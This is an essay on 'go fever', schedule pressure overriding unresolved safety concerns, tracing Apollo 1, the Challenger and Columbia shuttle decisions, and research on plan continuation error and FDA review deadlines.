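# Go fever: schedule pressure and safety, from Apollo 1 to the AI companies

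## The Apollo 1 fire and the origin of the phrase, 1967 to 1968

"Go fever", also called "launch fever", is NASA slang for a group's urge to proceed with a launch, test or release despite known, unresolved safety concerns. The phrase is most closely associated with the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts on January 27, 1967. Writers have since applied it to the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and people now raise the same worry about AI companies competing to release new models.

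A case counts as go fever if someone raised a specific safety concern beforehand, there was pressure to keep a date or a lead, and the team went ahead with the concern unresolved. A team that works nights to meet a date but settles every safety question before it proceeds is merely in a hurry. If a team under no pressure kills someone through a danger nobody noticed, that isn't go fever either.

Psychology helps explain why sensible people do this. Sunk cost is the time, money and effort already spent on a project, which no later choice can recover. It shouldn't affect the decision to continue, but it usually does. Plan continuation error means keeping to a plan after conditions have changed enough to call for another. Pilots call it get-there-itis, as when one presses on toward an airport through worsening weather. People also don't want to look like the one person holding up the team. Together,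 these pressures can produce go fever even when nobody is reckless.

### Where the phrase comes from

The origin of the phrase "go fever" has no secure date. Popular accounts place it just after the fire but cite nothing printed at the time. One firmly dated use is from a 1998 documentary interview with the astronaut Walter Schirra, who commanded the Apollo 1 backup crew. According to the archive's summary of NOVA's *Interview with Walter "Wally" Schirra* (1998), he called both Apollo 1 and Challenger cases of "Go Fever". Schirra was looking back on both accidents 31 years after the fire, so the interview can't show that anyone used the phrase in 1967. Earlier printed uses may well exist.

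*The Tragedy of the First Apollo Mission to Space* (Stepko, 2018) quotes George Leopold's biography of the Apollo 1 commander, Gus Grissom, which calls go fever "a deadly malady". The biography came out in 2016, but Stepko mistakenly dates it to 1966, which would put the phrase in print before the fire. In its review of the biography, The Space Review said that Grissom had go fever too and was as willing as the rest of NASA to overlook the spacecraft's mounting problems.

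### The fire

In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. By January 1967 NASA had less than three years left and had not yet flown a crew in an Apollo spacecraft. It planned the first such flight for February 21. The "plugs out" test came before the flight. It was a countdown rehearsal in which the spacecraft would run on simulated internal power with its cables to the ground disconnected. The rocket beneath the spacecraft held no fuel.

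Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee climbed in at about 1 p.m. At 2:45, according to NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*, technicians began closing the hatches and filling the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch (psi). In space the cabin would hold oxygen at only 5 psi. In oxygen at 16 psi, most nonmetallic materials burn explosively and even steel can catch fire, according to *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, a NASA history reproduced online by Apollo Explorer. A stuck microphone and other radio trouble then delayed the countdown for most of an hour.

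At 6:30:55 p.m. instruments registered a brief electrical disturbance. Ten seconds later the crew reported a fire. The review board never proved what started it, but thought the most likely cause was an electric arc near the floor on the left side, where power wiring ran past the unit that supplied oxygen and cooling. The wiring's Teflon insulation resisted fire well but was easily damaged by abrasion. The flames climbed nylon netting and strips of Velcro, and about 15 seconds after the first report the rising pressure burst the cabin wall. The air inside was lethal about ten seconds after that.

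Three hatches separated the crew from the outside. The innermost opened inward, so the pressure of the fire held it shut. Even in good conditions, the crew needed at least 90 seconds to get out. NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch but rejected it because it feared the hatch might open by accident in space, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968). Pad workers, some in gas masks that were inadequate for dense smoke, took about five minutes to open all three hatches. By then the astronauts had died of asphyxia from toxic gases.

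The board could not name the spark, but it listed six conditions that led to the disaster:

- a sealed cabin pressurized with oxygen
- combustible materials throughout the cabin
- vulnerable wiring carrying the spacecraft's power
- vulnerable plumbing carrying a combustible and corrosive coolant
- inadequate provisions for the crew to escape
- inadequate provisions for rescue or medical help

### What people had warned about

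In 1964 Emmanuel Roth, a medical researcher, surveyed the literature on cabin atmospheres for NASA. As American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* recounts, he warned that natural fabrics, most synthetics and even materials sold as flame-proof would burn violently in pure oxygen. Engineers at North American Aviation, the company that built the spacecraft, also questioned the use of pure oxygen. According to the American Institute of Physics, NASA replied that a trained crew could manage the risk because the pressure was only 5 psi. This reply addressed only the risk in flight, and the cabin pressure on the launch pad was more than three times as high.

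Gary Johnson, an Apollo electrical engineer, said in a panel discussion that became NASA's *Apollo 1 Fire* (2019) that part of the oxygen and cooling system had burned in a pure-oxygen test almost a year before the Apollo 1 fire. The report on the earlier fire was classified, and Johnson never saw it, even though he had worked on the investigation.

The crew made the most specific complaint at a review on August 19, 1966, when they objected to the amount of netting and Velcro in the cabin. Afterward they gave Joseph Shea, NASA's manager for the Apollo spacecraft, a portrait of themselves at prayer, with a note that this time they had decided to go over his head. Shea told the staff to have North American remove the flammable material but did not follow up personally, and the netting and Velcro burned in the fire five months later.

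Other warnings were about the spacecraft's general condition. Shea's own chief of reliability listed 71 possible points of failure that the contractor had evidently done nothing to eliminate, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*. The spacecraft reached Florida with 113 significant engineering orders outstanding, and 623 more followed. "If that spacecraft had been a horse they would have shot it," said the NASA engineer Walt Williams, as quoted in McMurray's *Calculated Risk*, a review of the Grissom biography. Schirra's part is harder to judge. In the NOVA interview, he recalled warning Grissom about the potential for major trouble, but the NASA board wrote that in the debriefing after their last altitude-chamber test, Schirra's crew said they were satisfied with the spacecraft. The debriefing took place long before the interview, but a formal debriefing is unlikely to record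 private unease.

The Phillips review is probably the best-known warning, though it was not obviously about safety. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo program, took a team through North American's plants. The team told NASA in its report that it had visited because of the company's "continual failure" to make the progress Apollo required. The complaint was largely that the contractor was late, which makes the review as much an instance of schedule pressure as a caution against it. NASA witnesses told the Senate that the review's findings had nothing to do with the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were not so sure. They claimed no causal link, but pointed out that the Apollo 1 spacecraft had been on the production line during the inspection, and that some of Phillips's conclusions resembled the review board's.

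### Schedule, blindness or management

After the fire, flight director Gene Kranz told the flight controllers, "We were too gung-ho about the schedule," and said this had led them to shut out the problems they saw every day. The quotation comes from Kranz (2019), in *NASA Exploration Plans*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee half a century later, so the wording may not be exact. Walter Cunningham of the backup crew similarly recalled on the NASA panel that the schedule made fixes "tougher and tougher" to get. But he also said that the crews had no special concern about the oxygen or this test, and that they never expected the February launch date to hold.

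Better evidence comes from James Webb, the head of NASA, who explained the redesigned spacecraft to the Senate committee in November 1967. Webb said that some of the changes drew on knowledge that NASA already had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule." He gave the removal of combustible material as an example of a change, but he was also discussing things NASA had learned only from the fire, and he did not say which group the example belonged to. His testimony is therefore close to, but not quite, an admission that NASA left a known hazard in the cabin to keep to its schedule.

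The paperwork for the test also looks hurried. A 209-page revision of the procedure came out at 5:30 the evening before. NASA and the contractor were supposed to sign a completed list of everything that had to be settled before the test could start, but they agreed orally to proceed without it. The NASA board found that the late revision did not contribute to the accident.

Hardly anyone thought the test was dangerous, which weakens the schedule explanation. NASA routinely classed a test as hazardous if it involved fuel, cryogenic systems, high-pressure tanks, live explosives or the altitude chamber. A plugs-out test involved none of these, so no fire or medical team stood by. The crew had asked to practice an emergency exit during this test because they thought it was safe, whereas the next one, with a fueled rocket, counted as hazardous. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, the safety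 office at the Kennedy Space Center, where the test took place, regarded the failure to class it as hazardous as the key to the whole board report.

Past success had a lot to do with this. The Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had used pure oxygen without a fire, and the Apollo 1 cabin had already spent more than six hours filled with pure oxygen at above normal air pressure, about two and a half times as long as on the day of the fire. Glynn Lunney, another flight director, told the NASA panel that "we did it on Mercury and Gemini" was the closing argument whenever the subject came up. NASA officials also believed they had removed every source of ignition. The Senate committee concluded that a long run of successes had produced overconfidence and complacency.

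Frank Borman, an astronaut who sat on the review board, was asked on the panel's video whether the pressure to reach the Moon by 1970 had contributed to the accident. He said no, and praised Kennedy for setting a time limit. He blamed management, saying that Shea reported to Washington, kept the director of the Houston center poorly informed, and ran a group that thought it had little to learn from Gemini. That account would explain why the experience of other engineers didn't reach the people who needed it. It is less convincing as an argument that the schedule played no part, because a deadline can be good for the program and still be the reason nobody removed the Velcro.

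So the Apollo 1 fire, the case most closely tied to the phrase, fits it only in part. NASA was under pressure, and it sealed the hatches with the crew's specific concern about flammable material still unresolved. Go fever fairly describes the acceptance of the spacecraft, but it poorly describes the decision to go ahead with the test on January 27, because the people in charge had no fear of fire to override. "I think everyone overlooked the fact that this was a dangerous test," Borman said in NOVA's *Interview with Frank Borman*.

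### The halt and Apollo 8

No Apollo crew flew for almost 21 months. NASA classed all tests in pure oxygen as hazardous, set up a flight safety office independent of the program, reduced the combustible material and built a hatch that opened quickly. For launches it replaced the pure oxygen with a mixture of 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen. The first crewed flight slipped from March 1968 to May and then to the autumn, and the Senate committee found no fault with the delay. The committee called the target date essential to managing the program but insisted that safety come first, even if that meant missing the date.

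The pressure continued after the fire. On the morning of Apollo 7's launch in October 1968, the wind exceeded the limit in a launch rule meant to protect the crew during an abort. Managers waived the rule. Schirra, the commander, objected but finally gave in. In a 2002 interview quoted by Air & Space Magazine's *The Flight (and Fights) of Apollo 7*, he described it as "a case of 'someone wanted to go.'" The launch went well, but the decision fits go fever better than the plugs-out test does, because the concern was known and managers went ahead under pressure anyway.

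By then NASA was preparing a much bolder mission. Its published plan had called for a third uncrewed flight of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, and then a crewed test of the spacecraft and lunar module together in Earth orbit. But the lunar module was running late, and in the summer of 1968 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union planned to send a spacecraft around the Moon before the end of the year. Borman's superiors asked him whether Apollo 8 could go to the Moon instead, without a lunar module, and he agreed on the spot. That left four months to prepare. In December 1968 Borman, Jim Lovell and Bill Anders circled the Moon ten times and returned to Earth.

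A rival's expected launch date put pressure on NASA's schedule and changed the order of the flights. The way NASA treated the open questions may have kept this from being go fever. Borman told NOVA that the planners had to work out whether the tracking network could support the flight, how to re-enter the atmosphere from the Moon, and whether to go into lunar orbit at all. They settled the outline in three or four hours in the office of Chris Kraft, the head of flight operations, who heard the competing views and had the authority to decide. The tracking specialists wanted a long stay in lunar orbit and Borman wanted a short one, so the crew stayed 20 hours. NASA also waited for Apollo 7 to prove the redesigned spacecraft before committing to the flight. The decision was hardly a plan continuation error, since NASA was giving up its earlier plan.

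But most of this account comes from an enthusiast whose mission succeeded. The Saturn V had flown only twice, and on the second flight, in April 1968, it had vibrated badly and two of its engines had shut down early. Engineers had worked on the faults, but they had not tested the repairs in flight before Borman's crew flew on the rocket. Leaving the lunar module behind also added risk. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon in 1970, the crew survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat, which the Apollo 8 crew could not have done.

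## The Challenger launch decision and the dispute over its cause, 1986 to 1996

Engineers spent the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch arguing against it, whereas few people had thought the Apollo 1 test dangerous. Challenger lifted off on the morning of January 28, 1986, and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing six astronauts and a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. A presidential commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, traced the accident to a leaking joint in the right-hand booster. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) also called the decision to launch "flawed", and people have disagreed ever since about what the flaw was.

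### How the seals worked

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. It shipped them in segments by rail to Florida, where workers joined them. At each joint, a tongue on the rim of one segment fitted into a groove on the next. Two rubber O-rings, each a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster to close the gap, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning fuel.

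At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring, the primary, across its slot and into the gap. The ring had to move quickly because the same pressure also bulged the steel walls and bent the tongue and groove apart. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring specialist, trusted the seal during the first 170 milliseconds. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds, he no longer thought the ring was very likely to seal, and by then the gap might be too wide for the second ring to close.

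Cold slowed all this down. The rubber shrank a little, the grease around it thickened, and the ring hardened. According to an exhibit from the Rogers Commission's hearings, rubber with a hardness of 70 at 70°F could reach 85 at 20°F. Boisjoly compared using a hardened ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In 1985 Thiokol ran a bench test of how well a ring kept touching the metal as the joint opened. At 100°F it never lost contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. So the second ring was a doubtful backup even on a mild day. But Thiokol told Marshall it had no reason to suspect that the primary ring would ever fail.

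### What earlier flights had shown

Engineers had known since a pressure test in 1977 that the joint opened when it should have closed. In 1979 two Marshall engineers called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". Their managers sided with Thiokol, mainly because full-scale test firings kept succeeding, as Dunar and Waring (1999) recount in *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of Marshall.

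The design allowed for no damage to the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned into one of them. A year later Marshall reclassified the joint as a part with no dependable backup, whose failure could kill the crew. Most of the engineers still believed the second ring would nearly always work.

One safety check made damage to the rings more likely. Technicians tested the rings by blowing compressed gas between them, and they raised the pressure because putty could hide a bad ring. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition hot gas jetted through the holes onto the rings. At the nozzle joint, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent at the lowest test pressure to 88 percent at the highest.

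In 1984 a Marshall review board calculated that erosion on the next flight could reach at most 0.090 inches. The board accepted the risk because a ring had still sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing. By the following year, officials were citing a "safety factor of three" because the burn on one flight had gone only a third as deep as a ring could stand. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, rejected this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He wrote that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was never meant to crack.

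Two flights in 1985 should have changed people's minds. In January, after the coldest launch so far, with the rings at 53°F, engineers found jet-black soot that had blown past two primary rings. In April a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and the gas damaged the ring behind it. Marshall responded by placing a formal constraint on further launches, but its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for six flights in a row, the last of them Challenger's. In July Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in a memo, *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, that if a failure like April's happened in a joint between segments, success would be "a jump ball". In August Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters about the erosion but said it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a new design, which would take 27 months.

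Nobody made the simplest check on temperature, which was to plot ring damage against temperature for the 24 flights before Challenger. This would have taken a few minutes. Of the 20 flights launched at 66°F or above, only three had damaged rings in the joints between segments, while all four colder flights had damage. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. That figure makes the evidence look a little stronger than it was, because the cutoff between warm and cold was chosen after seeing the results.

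### The teleconference of January 27

High winds on January 27 forced the fourth postponement. NASA rescheduled the launch for 9:38 the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F. Allan McDonald, the director of Thiokol's motor project, was at the launch site and asked for a conference call. He told his colleagues in Utah that engineers, not program managers, should make the decision.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers presented their charts, and Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. The engineers didn't want to go so far outside their experience, but they hadn't shown that a ring would fail at 50°F or at 30°F. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't.

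NASA's managers had real arguments against the contractor's recommendation not to launch below 53°F. Soot had also blown past an O-ring on a 75°F flight, so Mulloy saw no proof that cold was the cause. He also thought that if the primary ring was slow to seal, the secondary ring would seal before the joint opened. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, pointed out that the motor was supposed to be qualified from 40 to 90°F, which made the 53°F limit look arbitrary.

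But this last objection should have stopped the launch too, as McDonald said, since the forecast was well below 40°F. He testified that he could see why NASA questioned 53°F, but not why it would accept anything under 40°F. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this was asinine, because so much propellant would hardly cool in a few hours even at 100 below zero.

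Mulloy also made the best-known remark of the night: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the commission that the quotation was out of context. He said he was objecting to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He doubted that anyone outside the room in Florida had heard him, but McDonald remembered him shouting it during the call. If the executives in Utah didn't hear the remark, it can't have swayed them, though it still shows Mulloy's state of mind.

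Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said management had to decide, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave in. Another argument raised in the discussion was that a ring with a deep cut had still sealed in tests. This was evidence that an eroded ring could seal, but it did not show that a cold ring would move in time to do so.

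At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended the launch, saying the data were inconclusive. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. According to *O-rings and production pressure* (Daniel Little, 2019), a discussion of McDonald's memoir, McDonald refused to sign the recommendation, so his superior Joe Kilminster signed it. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, and that Kilminster signed all such documents anyway. McDonald kept arguing after the call, saying he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had told NASA to fly the motor outside its limits.

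The people with the final say heard none of this. Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, and talked about ice on the pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Rogers later asked Aldrich, as well as the launch director, the head of the Kennedy Space Center and NASA's head of space flight, whether they had known of Thiokol's objections. All four said no, and the launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. Mulloy argued that his level of management had settled the issue, so he had no duty to report it to higher management.

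Go fever can't explain the final approval, because the officials who gave it knew of no concern to override. It can only describe the Marshall managers and the Thiokol executives. They would have disputed even that, arguing that the concern was resolved once Thiokol withdrew its objection. But the engineers had not changed their minds, and no new evidence about cold O-rings had come in.

### The pressure to fly

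NASA originally planned to launch the shuttle up to 60 times a year, according to GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress. By 1985 it had lowered the goal to 24 a year, to be reached by 1990. NASA managed nine flights in 1985, and the Rogers Commission concluded in its chapter "Pressures on the System" that even nine had strained the program. It doubted that NASA could have flown the 15 scheduled for 1986. Some contract workers at Kennedy worked 72-hour weeks. Spare parts were so scarce that technicians took from other shuttles 45 of the roughly 300 parts Challenger needed.

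The pace also left NASA with less information about the O-rings. Officials held Challenger's main readiness review on January 15, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. That shuttle's boosters had eroded O-rings as well, but inspectors did not finish examining them until four days after the review.

Most of this evidence concerns the program rather than the night of January 27. The commission looked for direct pressure from outside NASA and found none. According to one rumor, NASA wanted the crew in orbit for a live link during the president's State of the Union address, but everyone who would have arranged the link denied there was such a plan.

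Thiokol's position was more awkward. The company was the only supplier of the motors, and its contract was up for renewal. On December 26, 1985, NASA had published bidding rules for a second supplier, partly because Thiokol's competitors had lobbied for a share of the work. McDonald estimated that losing this business, together with a large order that NASA had put off signing, could cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars. Under the existing contract, the fee for saving money and delivering on time could reach 14 percent of the contract's value, while the fee for safety could not exceed 1 percent. But a lost shuttle would bring a large penalty, so an executive thinking only of money had a strong reason not to take the risk.

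The commission found that Thiokol's management reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's comments had made much difference to him. Lund's testimony is more convincing because it was less flattering to him. He said that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening the executives found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't.

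### Business before safety, or a drifting standard

Little concludes from McDonald's memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), that senior people at both organizations put business and production ahead of safety. The engineers understood the problem well and had worried about it for at least a year, but their executives overruled them while a contract was at stake. Little therefore considers the disaster avoidable and the executives culpable.

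The sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for a case of organizational misconduct, and the commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers", she told Columbia Magazine for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind after reading the original documents in the National Archives, where she found that NASA had a clear procedure for making these decisions and had consistently followed it. In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she noted that even the harshest critics, including McDonald and Boisjoly, had not accused anyone of knowingly breaking safety rules that night to keep to a schedule.

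Vaughan called her explanation the normalization of deviance. People gradually accept a departure from the design or the rules because earlier departures did no harm. The first burned ring surprised the engineers, but they studied it, made a repair, and flew again without an accident. The next burned ring fell within their experience. By late 1985 Mulloy was telling headquarters that flights with eroded rings had no anomalies. In Vaughan's account, nobody had to choose the schedule over safety on January 27, because pressure had already shaped what they thought was safe. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA volume, quotes her listing "production pressures" among the features of the culture in which the anomalous became normal.

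McDonald's account better explains the reversal. The data were the same before and after the caucus, and the people who changed the answer were the ones who dealt with the customer. His account also explains why the burden of proof shifted. Marshall was usually more cautious than its contractor, and at least two Marshall employees said at the time that it was odd to see the roles reversed.

This explanation fits the earlier years less well. Thiokol's engineers had agreed to keep flying with damaged rings, and as late as mid-January they did not say in their formal presentations that the joint was too dangerous to fly. Greed also poorly explains Hardy's conduct, since he had no contract to win and offered to stop the launch if Thiokol held firm. Dunar and Waring argue that Marshall's managers sincerely believed the joint was safe, and that the commission gave their side too little weight.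 Their account is a NASA history, which warrants some caution, but most of the test reports and review minutes they cite predate the accident.

Vaughan's account explains those years well but is weaker on the night before the launch. Normalization explains why people accepted damage within their experience. A launch at 26°F was far outside it, and the engineers objected on those grounds. They had worked in the same culture and accepted the same burned O-rings, so something else must explain why they opposed the launch when the executives approved it. The two accounts probably describe different stages. Years of successful flights made the risk look ordinary, and then on January 27 a worried supplier gave way to a customer who wanted to launch.

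### What 24 successes were worth

Feynman's figures suggest that the managers' confidence was unreasonable. He found that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at around 1 in 100. The managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

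The managers could point to 24 flights without a loss. If every flight carries the same risk *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of 24 successes is therefore 0.99^24, or about 79 percent, at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, and 99.98 percent at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The record was only about 1.27 times as likely if the managers were right. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely should have ended up 56 percent confident in the managers' estimate. For the record to favor that estimate by ten to one, NASA would have needed about 230 flights without a loss, or nearly ten years at 24 flights a year.

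A loss on the 25th flight, by contrast, was nearly 800 times as likely on the engineers' figure as on the managers'. The calculation also favors the managers, because it treats all flights as equally risky. Most of the 24 earlier flights had launched in warm weather, so they gave little evidence about the risk of launching in the cold.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' number. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the number because they had lost touch with their engineers. He did not choose between these explanations, which resemble the two sides of the dispute between Little and Vaughan. He was surer about the effect of the schedule. He wrote that when engineers could not work fast enough to meet the original safety criteria, officials altered the criteria, "often with apparently logical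 arguments", so that they could certify flights in time.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If executives knowingly put business ahead of safety, NASA should hold them responsible, separate contract negotiations from launch decisions, and give engineers a direct line to the launch director. If the standard for acceptable risk had gradually loosened, replacing the managers would do little, because their successors would inherit the same standard. NASA would need outsiders to re-examine risks the group had already accepted, and a flight rate low enough to leave time for that.

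Feynman found something like this second remedy already in use by the team that wrote the shuttle's flight software. An independent group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. He saw no sign of the gradual lowering of standards he had found in the boosters and main engines, although the programmers worked for the same agency and supported the same flights. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they considered them expensive and no longer necessary.

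## Columbia, Starliner and the research on schedule pressure, 1997 to 2026

Cutting back tests that rarely find anything saves money and does no visible harm. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained accidents as the result of many small savings like this. He pictured an organization's daily work as a point moving within a space with three edges. Crossing the first edge bankrupts the organization, crossing the second gives its staff more work than they can do, and crossing the third results in an accident. Managers push the point away from bankruptcy and staff push it away from overwork, and both tend to push it toward an accident. In the caption to his diagram, which *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) reproduces, Rasmussen wrote that under strong pressures behavior "will very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable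 performance".

People can't see this boundary. A manager notices a budget overrun within weeks, but no regular report shows how much safety margin remains. Backup systems hide the loss especially well, because removing one layer of protection has no visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen therefore expected little from telling people to be careful, and wanted organizations to make the limits visible. His model explains a slow drift better than a decision on a particular night, and it is so loose that almost any accident fits it afterward. Groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a close-knit group suppressing doubts to stay in agreement, is different because it can happen without a deadline or a shortage of money.

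### Pilots, near misses and drug deadlines

Pilots provide some of the best evidence on plan continuation error. Dale Rhoda and Margita Pawlak of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (1999) compared weather radar with the tracks of airliners arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth. Crews flew through the storm in about two-thirds of nearly 2,000 encounters with thunderstorms. They were more likely to do so close to the airport, after dark, behind another aircraft, or when running more than 15 minutes late. The result for late flights suggests schedule pressure, but storms also delay flights, so the late crews may have had fewer ways around the weather.

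Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. The Flight Safety Foundation found that crews do this in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. Abandoning a landing takes extra time and fuel, and most unstable approaches still end safely, so pilots may have learned that they can usually continue without an accident.

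In a simulator experiment by Douglas Wiegmann, Juliana Goh and David O'Hare (2002), pilots who met bad weather early in a cross-country flight flew longer into it before diverting than pilots who met it late. The sunk-cost explanation predicts the opposite, because the pilots who met it late had already invested more time in the flight. The pilots who met the weather early were also more optimistic about the conditions, and the researchers concluded that misreading the weather explained at least part of the behavior. So some pilots who seem to accept a risk in order to arrive may not have recognized it.

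Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) studied what people learn from near misses. In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an uncrewed spacecraft project. The manager's decisions were the same in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, escaped disaster by luck, or failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one and much better than the one who failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who learned that it had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive, even though everyone was given the same odds of damage. Neither experiment tested a deadline, and participants had nothing real at stake, but the results help explain why people often don't slow down after a close call.

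The most direct evidence on deadlines themselves comes from medicine. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has aimed to finish its reviews by target dates. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. In the original version of their study, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline drugs, and the odds of a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal figure was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

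FDA officials replied that the data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support the conclusion. Carpenter's team published corrected figures but maintained that the association was real, and a 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues found it again. Even if the association is real, the deadline may not be the cause. A drug with a troubling safety record takes longer to review, so it is more likely to still be under review when the deadline approaches. The studies can't fully separate this effect from the effect of rushing.

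### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On February 1, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) devoted a section of its report to NASA's plan to launch Node 2 on February 19, 2004, more than a year after Columbia's last launch. Node 2 would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station was late and over budget, and if NASA missed the date, it risked losing White House and congressional support for expanding the station. By all accounts, managers could meet the date when they first approved it in 2001, but by the late summer of 2002 they needed to fly ten missions in less than 16 months.

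NASA headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the target date for launching Node 2. More than half the slides in monthly briefings to the head of NASA typically covered the days of slack remaining before that launch. To recover time, managers scheduled work over the holidays, planned a third shift, and skipped or deferred some tests they had previously called requirements. In December 2002 they estimated that Node 2 would probably launch between March 19 and April 19, but the official target did not change. Columbia's last flight was not going to the station, but NASA was counting on the shuttle for later station missions and planned to refit it as soon as it returned.

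When the board asked people at NASA whether the pressure was excessive, senior managers said no and the workforce said yes. The board thought the evidence favored the workforce. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, as saying that "every manager – to a person" had denied any schedule pressure. The managers may not have been lying, since Rasmussen's model would predict this kind of disagreement: each saving was small, and the managers who asked for it did not do the extra work.

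Foam had been a problem since the first shuttle flight in 1981, when debris damaged so many heat-resistant tiles that NASA replaced more than 300. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but it did on most flights. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), from the board, recounts how engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights, a clear case of what Vaughan had called the normalization of deviance. In 1988 debris knocked a tile off Atlantis at a spot that happened to have a thick aluminum plate underneath. The commander later said that without the plate, the heat might have burned through.

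The decision that best fits go fever came three months before Columbia's launch. In October 2002 Atlantis lost a piece of foam about 12 inches long from the bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand near the struts that joined the shuttle to its tank. The foam gouged the insulation on one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. NASA had classified every earlier bipod foam loss it knew of this way. This time managers ordered a study of the cause, due after the next launch. They later moved the due date until after Columbia's return.

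At the readiness review on October 31, the manager of the tank project argued that foam had never endangered a shuttle in 112 flights. He also said that the ramp's design had not changed, which was untrue. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that foam would not come off the same area. The board later counted seven losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 percent. NASA intended to make two flights, including Columbia's, before finishing its study. At the rate the board found, the chance of at least one more loss in those two flights was about 19 percent, compared with 2 percent on the safety office's figure.

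The board was inconsistent about how much the schedule mattered. Delaying the next flight past early December would have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit and made the target date for Node 2 impossible to meet. The board wrote that the need to keep to the schedule "appears to have influenced" the decision to fly. Its conclusion says that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam that hit the booster and the foam that hit Columbia, while the introduction to the same chapter says that the goal of finishing Node 2 "encouraged" managers to continue flying. The more cautious wording is easier to defend, because the board had good evidence of pressure and of a bad decision, but nobody told it that they had waived the foam problem to save the date.

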